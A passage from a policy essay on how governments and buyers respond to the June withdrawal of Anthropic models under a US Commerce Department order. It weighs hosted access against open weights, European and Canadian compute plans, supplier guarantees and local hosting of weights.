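American policy does little about the open models that can replace hosted access. The White House's framework for advanced AI relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and leaves open models out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

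### What governments are buying and building

The European Commission announced a technology package on 3 June, nine days before the Commerce Department's letter. The package aims to triple data center capacity in the European Union within five to seven years. The Commission put total investment in chips, data centers, cloud services, AI and open-source software at €422 billion over a decade, but has not confirmed who will pay. Canada launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June, with computing infrastructure of its own and a national supercomputer, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

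The withdrawal therefore did not cause either plan, though it may have made both easier to defend. Similarly, the closure of the AEC's order book in 1974 did not start Urenco or Eurodif. Nolan reports that the European Parliament had already replaced Google with a French search engine, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public bodies off Microsoft's services.

Europe is still far from self-sufficient. It depends on outside suppliers for 70 percent of its cloud computing, and the United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Europe's leading model developer, France's Mistral, was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion in June but trailed its American competitors. Under the Commission's proposal, only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The competition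 economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

The French council wants governments to buy more from European companies and to reserve part of the continent's public supercomputers for research on advanced models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, preferred smaller and more efficient models. She doubted that closing the gap would be worth the cost if European models were only a few percentage points worse.

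Wachter's approach suits a government that mainly wants working public services, since small models need fewer chips and less electricity. It would not satisfy a defence ministry that expects its opponents to have the best models available.

### The argument over access-only sharing

Buyers who object to hosted services can now cite the June withdrawal as evidence. A customer that did nothing wrong could still lose access because of a safety report about someone else's use of the model. The provider can also raise its prices. The French council argues that investors have been subsidizing AI, and that this will probably change when OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public.

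Privacy is another objection. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards, and acknowledged that this had "real costs for us with customers". A provider has to see some of what its users do to investigate misuse, so stronger protection against misuse tends to mean less privacy for legitimate users.

The buyer's engineers also learn less from hosted access. They can learn to build applications, but they cannot examine the weights or practise training a model of that size. The French council complained that France offered few chances to work on the most advanced models, which made it harder to keep talented people. It also worried that outside researchers would find it harder to audit models if fewer developers published them.

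Suppliers can cite the same withdrawal in their favor. Whether or not the Amazon report justified the withdrawal, Anthropic removed both models the day it received the order and restored Fable 5, with a correction, less than three weeks later. It could have done neither if it had published the weights on 9 June.

A hosted service is also easy to extend. Anthropic, for example, is to provide Claude to 50,000 Tata Consultancy Services employees in 56 countries under a partnership with the company. To give them the weights instead, Anthropic would have to find secure computers in each country or let the employees connect to a data center elsewhere, which would be another hosted service.

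The French council suspects that large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to protect their revenue. Commercial motives are a good reason to ask for evidence, but a restriction can be both profitable and justified. When a model has a dangerous new ability, the case for hosting it is strong during the months before comparable open models appear. After that, the provider can still stop misuse of its own model, but a determined attacker can use another one. Honest customers, meanwhile, still face the disadvantages of depending on the provider.

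### Guarantees, second suppliers and local hosting

A long-term contract with the provider would protect a customer against price increases and business decisions, but it would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department whatever it had promised its customers. A useful guarantee would have to come from the American government, but even then, India's experience at Tarapur shows that a later Congress can change the terms.

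A narrower promise might be easier to keep. The United States could agree to give foreign hospitals and power companies, say, 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model they already use, so that they have time to test a replacement. But Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it evidently regarded the Amazon report as urgent.

Using several providers, as Carney recommended, protects against a failure at one company, but less against government restrictions if all the companies are American. A Canadian bank that had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in June would have found OpenAI's newest model restricted too. The bank would do better with a second provider in another country, or with an open-weight model on computers it controls. It would have to test the replacement regularly and pay for some capacity it seldom used, but such a backup is probably the most practical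 protection for buyers that can tolerate a somewhat weaker model for a while.

Whether local hosting protects against a cut-off depends on who controls the weights. The French council concluded that keeping data and computing in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not stop an American company from switching off its service. A licensed French operator with its own copy of the weights could keep the model running. But if the developer had to renew a key every month, the American government could order it to stop renewing, and the operator would lose the model at the end of the month. Without such keys, the operator would be safe from a cut-off, but the developer could no longer be sure of withdrawing a faulty model. The two sides would have to agree on how long the model should keep running after a dispute begins.

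A transfer of weights would also need approval at the start. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights, unlike access to answers, is probably a release of technology, so the United States has a firmer legal basis for refusing the transfer. After approving a transfer, it would be in much the same position as after a sale of reactor fuel, relying on contractual promises and the threat of withholding newer versions.

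Published rules would make hosted access more dependable without transferring any model weights, because a foreign customer could judge which problems were likely to interrupt its service. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a transparent process set out in law. It has also proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on added ability, since other models could do the same work.

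The Trump administration reportedly completed its framework for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.
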